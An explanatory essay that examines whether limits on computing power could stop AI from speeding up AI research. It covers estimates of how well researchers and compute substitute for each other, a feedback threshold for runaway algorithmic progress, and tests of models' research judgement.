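AI researchers have to test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power and time. This limits how much faster thinking can speed up their work, even though it needs no cell cultures or clinical trials. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute to train the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

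If an AI company suddenly had ten times as many researchers but no more computers, each researcher would have a tenth of the computing power for experiments. The company would still make much faster progress if good judgement can replace experiments, but otherwise most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments, as in Amdahl's law. The outcome again depends on an elasticity of substitution, here between researchers and experimental compute.

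Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to see how the mix of the two inputs changed with their relative prices. Their basic calculation gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which makes the inputs good substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. The data aren't enough to show which version is correct.

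Companies use a large share of their compute for experiments, which shows that they find experiments valuable at current prices. It doesn't show how they would manage if researchers became much cheaper, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

Another limit may come from the size of the final training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that improved training methods save much more computation in large models than in small ones. In an extreme version of this, a model's capability might be

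C = min(A, T) · T,

where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds a larger computer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also suggest a less restrictive reading of Gundlach's results. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computers and looked for such methods. If the supply of computers stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

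### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists that includes Whitfill and Wu, ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find still better algorithms. Opposing this is the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The process accelerates only if

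(return to research) × (extra research from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1.

They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. From past models, they estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency, so that training a model to a given level takes a third of the computation, adds about 7 points to the index. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. On that assumption, each tripling of efficiency makes further progress about three times as hard. To keep progress at the same pace, the 7 points gained must triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

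To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers by then. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the staff's estimate is too high, so the true figure would be lower still.

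But the 9% estimate is an average, and the benefit is probably rising, as Cunningham and colleagues agree. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the benefit over that stretch would have been about 17% per point, enough to pass the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months.

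The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. If research effort had been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The companies haven't published the spending figures that would narrow this range.

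An acceleration could also begin and then stall. If AI can reduce only the expenses that make up half the cost of training a model, the total can't fall by more than half, by the same logic as Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have limited room to continue, since a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. And AI might become very good at problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at choosing which new ideas to pursue.

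Anthropic has tested that last ability by comparing its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The company was judging its own product, and making a single decision is much less than carrying out a research programme. Still, the result suggests that AI is improving at some of the judgement that might otherwise become the bottleneck.

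METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities and employs the paper's lead author, calls the calculation "very loose". In METR's note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The paper's ideal test would be for an AI company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
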